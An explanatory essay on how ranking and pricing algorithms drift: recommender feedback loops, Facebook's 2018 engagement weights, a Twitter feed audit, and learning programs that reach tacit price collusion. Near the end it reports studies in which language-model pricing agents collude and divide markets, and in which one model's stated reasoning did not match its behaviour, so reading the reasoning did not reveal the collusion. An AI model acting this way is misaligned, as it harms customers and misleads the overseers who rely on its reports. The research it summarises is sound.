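The researchers doubt that the celebrities changed the viewers rather than the algorithm. One reason is that the effect of a persuasive message or a novelty should fade once the videos are gone. Also, if the videos had made viewers more attached to the platform in general, they would probably have watched more live broadcasts too. Live viewing, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change.

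To test whether the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, the researchers split viewing into two factors:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommendations played

The recommender controls how many videos it recommends in each category, and users decide what share of them to play. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment gained the most recommendations (p < 0.001). Users also played a larger share of the recommended videos in almost every category, but this increase had no significant link to celebrity content (p = 0.23). An advertisement for celebrities should have raised that share most in the related categories, whereas better matching of individual videos to users would raise it in every category.

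This is a good test, but the evidence is indirect because it concerns the contents of feeds, not the recommender's internal estimates. The lack of a statistically significant relationship across 38 categories does not prove that there is none. People may also watch a different mix of videos at night, so extra night viewing could change the daily mix even if the recommender had learned nothing new. The researchers also point out that the share of celebrity content rose most among users who had previously received a moderate amount, about whom the recommender had the most to learn, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

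The basic finding, that overall use rose during the campaign, is firmer. The calculation overstates its precision by treating each user's eight days as independent observations, but the finding would hold under the harshest correction for this. The comparison may even understate the effect. The platform trains its models on data from all users, so the control group's feeds may have shifted in the same direction.

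The experiment supports part of the theory. In a live system, a tiny change in what people saw was followed by weeks of changed recommendations and viewing. The effects shrank over time, so the experiment does not show a spiral. Luo and colleagues describe the change as the correction of a mistaken estimate, and the platform earns money from time spent in the app. But the campaign's stated aim was to get people to sleep, and by that measure the system moved in the wrong direction.

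### Ways to break the loop, and what they cost

The most direct remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option that the current model does not rank first in order to learn from the result. An airline can protect extra seats for full-fare passengers on a few randomly chosen flights and see how many sell. If the full fare is 1 and the discount fare is 0.7, ten extra protected seats break even when seven sell. If only five sell, the airline earns 5 instead of the 7 it would have earned from ten discount tickets, so the experiment costs it the equivalent of two full fares.

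A recommender loses more plays by testing new items when those items are worse. Showing song B another few hundred times would lose no plays, because it is as good as song A, but the platform's operators cannot know that in advance. If the platform fills 1% of its slots at random, and random items get half as many plays as chosen ones, it loses 0.5% of its plays. If it makes a million recommendations a day, that 1% is 10,000 random showings. With a catalogue of 100,000 items, that is one showing a day for every ten items, so learning about the whole catalogue would take months.

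Exploration can also speed up drift. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the perfectly informed recommender, its user's interests moved to extremes faster, because the noise helped it find the items that reinforced themselves most. Larger amounts of noise slowed the process again. They found that continuous random exploration worked best with a catalogue that grows at a steady rate or faster, so that the system can limit how often it shows any one item, though a streaming service has to pay for the new items.

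Another approach keeps the same decisions but corrects the model for what it could not observe. If a platform showed an item to a random one in 100 eligible users, an analyst can count each play 100 times to estimate how many plays it would have had if everyone had seen it. But a few chance plays then swing the estimate, and this weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of being shown. The method also requires a record of what the system showed and how likely it was to show it. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting made their simulated users better off and their choices less alike. They advise companies to at least log which recommender was running when each choice was made.

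Pedregal and Trapero model the shop that sells out by treating sales as equal to demand only up to the stock on hand, and estimating any demand beyond that statistically. In their simulations, this model avoided the decline. The shop must know its stock limit for each day, and the most accurate version also needs hourly sales. The simulated demand came from the same family of models that they fitted, so real demand would be a harder test. Their results also suggest a cruder remedy, which is to stock more bread and accept that more of it will go unsold. The ordinary forecast became more accurate when the shop aimed to run out less often, because its sales then came closer to true demand.

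Better models of customer behaviour do not always stop the spiral. Eijken simulated a pricing method that allows for passengers who switch between fares, and found that it weakened the spiral without eliminating it. He adds that stopping the spiral should not be the goal in itself, since a method that stops it can still produce poor revenue. An airline that never updated its protection level would have no feedback loop, but it would also miss every real change in demand.

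These remedies give a system better information about what people will buy or watch, but they leave open whether it should be maximising purchases or viewing. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could run deliberate campaigns to discover hidden preferences. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the purpose of the sleep campaign, because a recommender that learns more about what people will watch can also keep them watching longer.

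## When the signal a ranking system maximises parts from what people want

Companies usually have some evidence for a proxy, such as clicks, when they adopt it. They may have found, for instance, that people who click more are also more satisfied. But that evidence comes from the feed before the system began to maximise clicks, and maximising clicks changes the feed.

An invented news site shows how the two can separate. Its staff decide what share of the front page, x, to give to provocative stories. Clicks and reader satisfaction both stand at 100 when there are none, and then follow

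clicks = 100 + 40x

satisfaction = 100 + 40x − 80x²

A few provocative stories make the page livelier, so clicks and satisfaction both rise at first. Satisfaction peaks at 105 when a quarter of the page is provocative, returns to 100 at half, and falls to 60 when the whole page is. Clicks keep rising, to 140. The gap between them is 80x², where x is the provocative share of the page, so it quadruples whenever that share doubles.

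Suppose the staff add one percentage point a month because each step brings 0.4 more clicks. For the first 25 months satisfaction also rises, so anyone who checks the proxy will conclude that it works. After that, each step lowers satisfaction by more than the last, but still brings 0.4 more clicks. Readers don't become worse off than they were at the start until after month 50.

### How one weight changes the feed, and then the posts

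Few feeds have a dial for provocation, but a weight in the scoring formula can act as one, because changing it can reorder posts.

Take two posts that compete for the top of one feed. A friend's holiday photograph would get a like from 20% of viewers and a comment from 1%. A post insulting a politician would get a like from 6% and a comment from 2%. If a like counts 1 and a comment counts w, the scores are

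photograph = 0.20 + 0.01w

insult = 0.06 + 0.02w

Raising w from 5 to 30 increases the photograph's score from 0.25 to 0.50 and the insult's from 0.16 to 0.66, so the insult moves ahead. These two posts swap places at w = 14, but another pair would swap at a different value, so there is no single weight at which the whole feed changes.

The weight can also change what publishers post. Suppose views are proportional to scores. At a weight of 5, posts like the photograph get 56% more views than insults, but at a weight of 30, insults get 32% more views than posts like the photograph. At the higher weight, a publisher can see from its audience figures that insults get more views, even if it doesn't know the formula, and it will probably post more of them. If others do the same, the available posts become angrier, even for readers who never comment.

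Engineers can change a ranking weight in a day, but publishers may need months to work out what is doing well and change what they make. An A/B test on a small share of users measures how those users respond to the new ranking but misses most of the change in what publishers make, because publishers write for their whole audience, and most of that audience is still served by the old formula.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

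Facebook changed its formula this way in 2018. Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress in 2021.

In January 2018, Facebook's head of News Feed announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the site would favour posts likely to start conversations, and would show more from friends and family and less from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to improve users' well-being, and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. The company also had a less publicised motive, according to internal documents described in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017,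 and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

According to Metz's CNN account, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the team had little more than a month to choose the weights. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore depended partly on how well each kind of response kept people posting, and not only on how much it meant to them.

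A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and an RSVP to an event earned 15 (Hagey and Horwitz give 30). A "significant" comment, meaning one with at least roughly five different words, earned 30, as did a significant message or reshare. Facebook reduced the points for distant relationships, multiplying them by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's insult of five different words therefore earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes without any reduction.

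*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in The Washington Post, reports that since 2017 Facebook had counted each "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reaction as five likes. One employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that it was possible. Zuckerberg once suggested in a public comment that users could click the angry face to show that they disliked something, but under the formula this would have led them to see more of it.

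The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and, for the most part, increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a November 2019 research note described by Metz, the new metric increased time spent in the News Feed.

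In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook in surveys that the quality of their feeds had declined. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He cited a list of things white people supposedly say, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed or argued about race. In November a Facebook researcher checked and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. After looking at 13 other popular publishers and sites, the researcher concluded that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed.

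On 1 April 2019, Facebook researchers reported complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers had heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

These witnesses had interests of their own. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that campaigns on insults may prefer to blame an algorithm. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% in 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, before Facebook changed the formula, so the dispute may explain much of the rise.

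Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Journal: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. The internal researchers had made a narrower claim: that the formula rewarded outrage and that publishers and parties had adapted to it. The click data and the parties' accounts support that claim but do not show how much angrier the feed became.

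### How long the corrections took

Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction in three steps.

| Points per click | January 2018 | Later in 2018 | During 2020 | From about 1 October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Like" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Love" | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| "Angry" | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and on toxic or low-quality posts. By July, employees were discussing a proposal to count several of the emoji as one like or as nothing. Facebook dropped the proposal at the last minute because it did not want to distinguish between emotions, according to Merrill and Oremus. In 2020 further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of all the emoji to 1.5 likes and then, in September, decided on zero for "angry". That was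 32 months after it launched the new formula and at least nine months after its data scientists had confirmed the problem.

Once the angry reaction's weight was zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they were as active as before. The company had apparently gained little from a weight that did some harm. But anger was a small part of the formula. In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At the original five points each, angry clicks would add about 2 billion points a week and love clicks 55 billion. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Post for concentrating on anger when all the new emoji had the same extra weight. Dropping the angry reaction probably had little effect on activity because people used it so rarely, and the result doesn't show how activity would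 have changed if the company had cut the 30-point weight on comments.

Facebook corrected the weight on comments and reshares more slowly. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later focused on a term that raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on it. Facebook reduced this term for civic and health posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the reduction. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the extension but would not launch it if it materially reduced the interactions metric.

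In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. This was 43 months after the launch and nearly three years after Peretti's email.

Facebook detected the problem within about a year of the launch and understood its causes fairly well by the end of 2019. It spent much of the remaining time deciding whether the problem was serious enough to justify a repair. By 2019, the formula was doing poorly on the well-being that Zuckerberg had promised. It had done well on comments and daily users, although by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that it was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

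The scoring system also weakened Facebook's remedies. Facebook could demote a suspect post by halving its score. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Even before the downranking fault of 2021–22, a post with such a high score could stay at the top of the feed after being demoted. Live video, which Facebook wanted to encourage, had a weight of up to 600, and the company capped it at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

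Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook has a team to track this down and limit it. A spokeswoman told CNN that the 2018 formula was no "sea change", since Facebook had already counted likes, comments and shares. She said the company had tested three strengths of the formula on a subset of users before launch, but such tests could not have measured how publishers would respond. The leaked documents also call for some caution. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former employee who had worked on content quality explained why outsiders easily misread what staff post internally.

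### What Twitter users said they wanted

People use ranked feeds more than unranked ones. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a May 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that use of Facebook drops immediately wherever the company switches ranking off. Higher use doesn't establish that people prefer what a ranked feed shows them.

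*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed while hiding the page. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged what emotions its author expressed, what they felt themselves, whether they wanted to see tweets like it and, if it was political, whether it attacked the other side.

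The researchers measured differences in units of the standard deviation of ratings in the chronological feed. Tweet authors' anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher in the ranked feed, and 0.75 higher among political tweets alone. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average ranked tweet above about 68% of the chronological ones. Hostility to the other political side was 0.24 higher. After reading ranked tweets, people felt 0.17 worse about that side and 0.08 better about their own. They also felt more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness.

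Overall, participants wanted to see tweets from the ranked feed slightly more than those from the chronological feed (by 0.06), but they wanted to see the ranked feed's political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site when they had the ranked feed. A team that tracked only time spent would therefore not have learned that users preferred the chronological feed's political tweets.

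The researchers then re-sorted each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new top ten tweets were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by stated wishes could therefore show people less from the other side. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this, though the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

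The audit found a gap between what people engaged with and what they said they wanted, but measured it only once, so it can't show whether the gap had grown. It may also understate the effect of ranking, because the chronological feed is not neutral. People follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and authors may write what the ranking rewards. The participants were younger than the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and more of them were Democrats (56% against 43%). They also rated every tweet in turn, which is unlike ordinary scrolling.

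Twitter became X in July 2023 and has since changed its ranking model. According to PPC Land, the code X published on 20 January 2026 uses a transformer, a type of neural network common in chatbots, adapted from xAI's Grok-1 language model. The version of 15 May 2026 still adds up weighted predictions, now for 19 actions, and gives negative weights to some that users take when they dislike a post. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the new code less transparent than it may seem. He says a preference for posts by Elon Musk, the owner, was visible in earlier versions, whereas a trained model now controls the selection. The 2023 figures therefore describe a system X no longer runs, and updating them would require a new audit.

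### Whether recommenders change the tastes they measure

In the examples so far, readers' tastes stayed the same while the weights and the posts changed. A stronger claim is that recommenders also change readers' tastes. If they do, even a survey of what people want could miss the drift, because people would have come to want what the system shows them.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give a formal version of this argument. They describe a user's tastes as a list of numbers, u, and a post as a matching list, x. The value of the post to the user is

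u · x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

and what the user sees in one round can change u in the next. If engineers train a system to maximise only the next response, it gains nothing from such changes. If they train it to maximise the total over many rounds, it can score higher by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

Suppose a user values cooking videos at 0.6 and football videos at 0.4. Each football video raises the value of the next one by 0.1, up to 0.9, while the value of cooking videos never changes. Ten cooking videos yield 6.0. Ten football videos yield 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8, then 0.9 five times, for a total of 7.5. The totals are equal after five videos, so over any longer period the system does better by showing football, even though its engineers never told it to change anyone's taste. Optimising over longer periods also has more benign uses, such as the long-term value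 term in Google's ranking of advertisements.

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate these shifts before they release a system. They would train a model on records of what users saw and chose, use it to simulate how tastes would develop under the new system, and compare the result with a course of development that they consider safe. The distance between the two is

sum over all rounds of (value of the chosen post with actual tastes − its value with safe tastes)

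If the safe tastes are the original ones, ten football videos give a distance of 7.5 − 4.0 = 3.5, and ten cooking videos give zero. The researchers also consider using the tastes people would develop if they saw random posts as the baseline. Both versions can flag changes that users welcome, such as a newly discovered love of football.

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the long-horizon system drove a varied group of users towards nearly the same taste. The short-horizon system, which maximised only the next response, did this to a lesser degree. By their measure, the long-horizon system was 35% worse than the short-horizon one, which was 40% worse than a system they had penalised for shifting users' tastes. But they built the simulated users on a model in which tastes shift, so the results cannot show that real users behave this way. They acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how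 much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

Much depends on how strongly people return to their original views. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, build in such a pull. If friends have no influence, a person who clicks on a recommended post moves to

new opinion = α × original opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommended opinion

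With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, someone who starts at 0 and keeps clicking on posts at 1 settles at 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. If they stop clicking, they drift back towards 0. In Jiang and colleagues' model, by contrast, an interest can move past any limit.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also show that users can limit the shift by clicking less whenever they have moved too far from their original opinion. This is difficult for people whose views have changed slowly, because they may not remember what they originally thought.

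Some evidence from real platforms counts against the stronger claim. Milli and colleagues cite work by Andrew Guess and others, who found that Facebook's and Instagram's ranking had no significant effect on users' hostility to the other political side, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. Milli and colleagues also cite studies of YouTube's supposed "rabbit holes", which found that viewers often reached extreme videos through outside links and subscriptions. After the sleep campaign on the Chinese video platform, Luo and colleagues concluded that the recommender had mostly learned tastes that viewers already had.

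The Facebook and Instagram results are evidence against large, quick changes in political attitudes. They are compatible with the drop of 0.17 in the Twitter audit, which participants reported immediately after reading each tweet and which may wear off. The Facebook and Instagram results are weaker evidence against slow change. To take invented figures, a feed that shifted attitudes by 0.01 standard deviations a month would shift them by 0.03 in three months, too little for most experiments to detect, and by 0.6 in five years. But the claim that feeds have slow effects is hard to refute, because its supporters can explain any null result by assuming a still smaller monthly shift. The experiments also measured political attitudes, whereas Carroll and colleagues' argument covers tastes of every kind.

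These experiments also could not detect the kind of change that the Polish party described. When researchers alter only some users' feeds, publishers and parties keep writing for everyone else. To measure their response, a platform would have to change its ranking for whole countries and compare them with others. Facebook did something similar in 2018, when it moved 11 countries to a milder version of the new formula with more video. Comparing party posts in those countries with those elsewhere would test the party's claim more directly, though Facebook did not choose the countries at random. Earlier that year, it had found that the formula was reducing daily use on Android phones in India.

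## Pricing algorithms that come to charge more without being told to

A pricing program can drift even if its objective is exactly what its owner wants. Suppose two shops sell similar goods, and each uses a program that learns from past sales how to maximise that shop's own profit. A shop that raises its price alone loses customers to the other, which keeps both prices down. But if both programs gradually learn to charge more, both shops earn more at their customers' expense, and neither owner has a reason to complain.

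The competitive price here means the price at which neither seller could earn more by changing its own price while the other's stayed the same. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. They call it collusion when sellers keep prices above that level by rewarding each other for high prices and punishing price cuts, and tacit collusion when sellers do so without an agreement.

### Two programs in a simulated market

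*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tests whether two learning programs in a simulated market would arrive at tacit collusion by trial and error. Each seller's product costs 1 to make. In every round, both programs choose a price at the same time from a list of 15. The competitive price is about 1.47, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is about 1.9. Each program receives its own profit and both sellers' prices from the previous round. It starts with no information about demand, cannot send messages and has no instruction to cooperate.

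The programs use a method called Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. Two previous prices with 15 possible values each make 225 possible situations. In each situation the program can charge any of 15 prices, so the table has 3,375 entries. Each entry, or Q-value, estimates the total profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards. After every round, the program updates one entry:

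new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × highest Q in the new situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how much a single result counts, and the discount factor, δ, sets how much later profits count. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old Q is 5.0, the profit is 0.3 and the highest Q in the new situation is 5.2. The new Q is then 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 4.94), or about 5.04, so one round of trading has changed one of 3,375 numbers by less than 1%.

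The last term in the formula makes collusion possible. This round's prices define the next round's situation, so if the rival tends to respond to a price cut with its own, the lower profits that follow gradually reduce the Q-value of cutting.

A program usually charges the price with the highest Q-value, but sometimes explores by picking one at random. The chance of a random choice in round t is e^(−βt), which starts at 100% and shrinks. In the experiment the researchers examined most closely, β was 0.000004, so the chance halved about every 173,000 rounds.

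They measured the outcome by

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (highest joint profit − competitive profit)

with each profit counted per seller. A gain of 0 means full competition and a gain of 1 means perfect collusion. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 simulated markets for each. The average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination, and 85% in the main experiment.

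### How the programs responded to a price cut

High prices alone are weak evidence that programs have learned to collude, because programs that learned badly might also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs with no memory of past actions restricted output, and so raised prices, even more than programs with memory. Programs without memory cannot punish a rival's price cut, so their high prices probably came from a failure to learn.

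Calvano and colleagues tested what held prices up in their own market by waiting until the programs had settled and then forcing one to undercut the other for a single round. In a typical case, both had settled at a price of 1.78. In the round after the forced cut, the other program lowered its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the undercutting program's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

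Small forced price cuts were more informative. After one, both programs lowered their prices below the level of the cut before raising them again. A system that only returned to its resting point after a disturbance would not be expected to move further away first.

The high prices also largely disappeared when punishment could not work. With δ at 0.35, so that future losses hardly counted, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse list of prices alone could account for a gain of about 12%. Programs without memory also gained little. In about half of the markets in the main experiment, each program's final strategy was the best response to the other's in the situations that arose, and the average shortfall from the best response was only 0.2%.

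Other researchers have questioned how general this finding is. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes argued in 2021 that the effect of pricing programs on competition can depend on how the programs learn. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the programs in that study explored mechanically, and that programs which explore at random do learn genuine collusion. If they are right, the outcome depends on a design choice that customers and regulators rarely see.

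### From the simulation to a real shop

The most practical objection is that learning takes too long. The researchers counted learning as complete when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. In the middle of their range of settings, this took 850,000 rounds on average, and with more exploration it took several million. Completing 850,000 rounds would take about eight years for a shop that reprices every five minutes and more than 2,300 years for one that reprices daily.

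But profits began to rise long before learning was complete, and a company could train its program in simulation before using it. Calvano and colleagues tested how well such training would carry over by pairing trained programs that had not learned together. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of the coordination had been specific to the old partner. The gain then recovered almost fully in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though a tenth of eight years is still almost ten months. Other kinds of program learn faster than Q-learning, which updates only one entry at a time, but the researchers left those for later work.

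Real markets are also more complicated. With three sellers the profit gain fell to 64%, and with four to 56%. Random swings in demand reduced it to 70–80%, depending on their size. The most damaging complication was a rival that entered and left at random, which pushed the gain below 60% and made many price cuts profitable. The researchers tested these complications one at a time, but a real shop would face several at once. It would also face competitors with different software, and theoretical work by Bichler and others in 2025 suggests such differences may remove the high prices altogether.

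The experiment therefore shows that programs can learn to collude, but not how often they do. It also shows that such collusion would leave little evidence, since the programs exchanged nothing but prices.

### Mistaking a rival's price rise for loyal customers

Sellers can also end up with high prices if their programs ignore the competition entirely. The cause is a statistical error, which two invented shops can illustrate. Each shop's weekly sales are

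sales = 100 − 2 × own price + rival's price

At the competitive price of 33.33, each shop sells about 67 units. Both shops regularly try slightly higher and lower prices to measure how customers respond, and neither records the other's price.

A shop that raises its price by 1 loses two sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only one if the rival also raises its price by 1 that week. If the rival's test prices rise by 0.5 on average whenever the shop's rise by 1, the shop will measure a loss of 1.5 sales. It therefore underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price, and raises its price.

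Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, work out where this process ends. They model sellers who repeatedly test prices, fit a straight line to their sales, and move part of the way towards the price that looks best. If A is the average movement in the rival's test price for each unit of movement in a shop's own, the two invented shops settle at

price = 100 ÷ (3 − A)

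If the tests are unrelated, A is 0 and the price stays at 33.33. If A is 0.5, the price is 40. If both shops always raise and lower their test prices together, A is 1 and the price is 50, which is what two colluding shops would choose. Economists have long used numbers like A, called conjectural variations, to describe what a seller believes about its rivals' reactions. The sellers in Light and Wang's model hold no such beliefs, but the error in their data makes them act as if they did.

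The rise can be slow. If A is 0.5 and each shop moves a tenth of the way to its target every week, the price rises from 33.33 to 33.89 in the first step, or 1.7%, and by less in later steps. After 26 weeks the price is about 39.3, up 18%, and each shop's revenue is up about 7%. A manager comparing forecasts with results in the first week would find that the shop had sold 0.3 units more than expected. Unlike the airline's spiral-down, this error raises the sellers' revenue, so they have little reason to look for it.

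Sellers' price tests can move together for ordinary reasons. Light and Wang point to marketplaces that limit how often software can update prices, repricing services that serve many sellers on the same schedule, programs that reset prices at night, and sales events such as Black Friday. A seller can remove the error this causes by recording its rivals' prices and including them in its model, or by making its tests independent of theirs.

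If sellers record only some of those prices, the result can go the other way. When small sellers track one dominant seller but not each other, A can become negative for them, even though everyone's tests tend to rise and fall together. Prices may then settle below the competitive level. The direction of the drift in a particular market is therefore hard to predict without knowing which sellers observe which others.

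The results are theorems that assume customers respond strongly enough to a seller's own price compared with its rivals' prices. They do not establish how closely real sellers' price tests move together. Earlier work by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt found that when two sellers ignored each other and ran no tests, their prices could end up competitive, fully cooperative or somewhere else, depending on where they started.

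### German petrol stations

Germany provides evidence from a real market. Software that sets petrol prices by machine learning became widely available there in 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it. Stations do not announce when they install such software, so the researchers inferred the timing from the stations' prices.

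Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, describe the method in a summary. For each station, they tracked how many times a day it changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it responded to changes in the oil price and in the local weather. They then looked for the week when each of these four measures changed most sharply. If at least two of these sharpest changes fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as having adopted the software. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software seems, from the suppliers' advertising, to have become widely available.

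Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office often helps to pay for new technology, so this share should affect adoption without depending on conditions at any one station. The results would be misleading if head offices made other changes at the same time that also affected margins.

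Adopting the software raised margins by about 15% on average, but stations with no local competitor gained nothing. Better demand forecasting should have helped those stations too, so the difference suggests that the software weakened competition. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station adopted it, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. After adoption, stations in those markets were also more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishments in the simulated market, although a simple rule to match every cut would produce the same behavior.

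The rise apparently took about a year. Assad and colleagues circulated a draft in September 2020, and econlife's *algorithmic gasoline prices* (2020), a blog post on the research, reports their hypothesis that the programs needed a year to learn collusive tactics. The delay favours that explanation over a built-in rule, because such a rule should have raised margins straight away. But the delay could also have arisen if station owners gradually gave the software more freedom, or if suppliers changed the software. The delay is less firmly established than the higher margins, and its cause is even less certain.

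If the delay is real, an owner or regulator who compared margins in the three months before and after installation would find no change and might conclude that the software was harmless. By the time margins rose, the software would have been in place for a year and, like Facebook's two-year-old bug, would be easy to overlook as the cause. A trial at a few scattered stations could miss the rise however long it ran, because margins rose only when every station in a small market had adopted the software.

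Drivers would have trouble noticing too. Suppose a station charges €1.40 a litre and keeps 8 cents of that as margin. A 40% higher margin adds 3.2 cents, or 2.3% of the pump price. Spread over a year, that is less than 0.3 cents a month, and changes in the oil price can easily move the pump price by more than that in a week. Comparing local stations would not help if they had all made the same increase.

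The researchers could find the effect because Germany collects and publishes detailed data on petrol prices. Even so, the 2020 draft appeared about three years after the software spread. Clark and Ershov point out that publishing prices also gives the programs training data and lets them monitor competitors perfectly, so the policy may have contributed to the higher margins as well as to their discovery. They know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software supplier or petrol brand.

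### Language models as pricing agents

Language models may not need the long learning period that makes Q-learning impractical. The concern, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), is that a language model can work in many markets from instructions in ordinary language, whereas earlier pricing programs often needed long training and competitors could exploit them.

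Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models as sellers in markets with two or three sellers, to find out whether someone reading a model's written reasoning could detect collusion. The most collusive model accurately reported that it intended to cooperate, but its account of how it reached its prices did not match its behaviour. The model whose account best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level in both kinds of market. Lee and Park conclude that reading the reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard.

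Models can also restrict competition by dividing up markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which simulated firms run by language models, with a memory of earlier rounds, divided several product markets among themselves without exchanging messages, each specialising in part of the market. An observer who looked only for price rises might have missed this.

These are also simulations, and they often make coordination easier than it would be in practice. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies pit identical or nearly identical agents against each other, whereas real firms differ in their models, instructions, information and update schedules.

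Faster learning could make price increases easier or harder to detect. If prices rose within days of a switch to a language model, investigators would have a date to start from. But if a model charged high prices for a new product from the first day, they would have no earlier, competitive price for comparison.

### Rents and shared software

In all these simulations, each seller's program learns separately, whereas landlords who used software from RealPage, an American company, shared a supplier. Renters alleged that RealPage and the landlords conspired to raise rents and exchanged competitively sensitive information about prices and leasing, according to Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), the law firms representing them. If so, the shared system could coordinate prices using data that competitors do not normally see, and no program had to learn by trial and error how a competitor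 would respond.

If competitors share pricing software, investigators can look for contracts, data transfers and messages, which exist from the start, but if each company's software learns separately, there may be only prices and code to examine. Clark and Ershov note that, in most jurisdictions, a company that adopts pricing software on its own does not break competition law, even if the result is tacit collusion.

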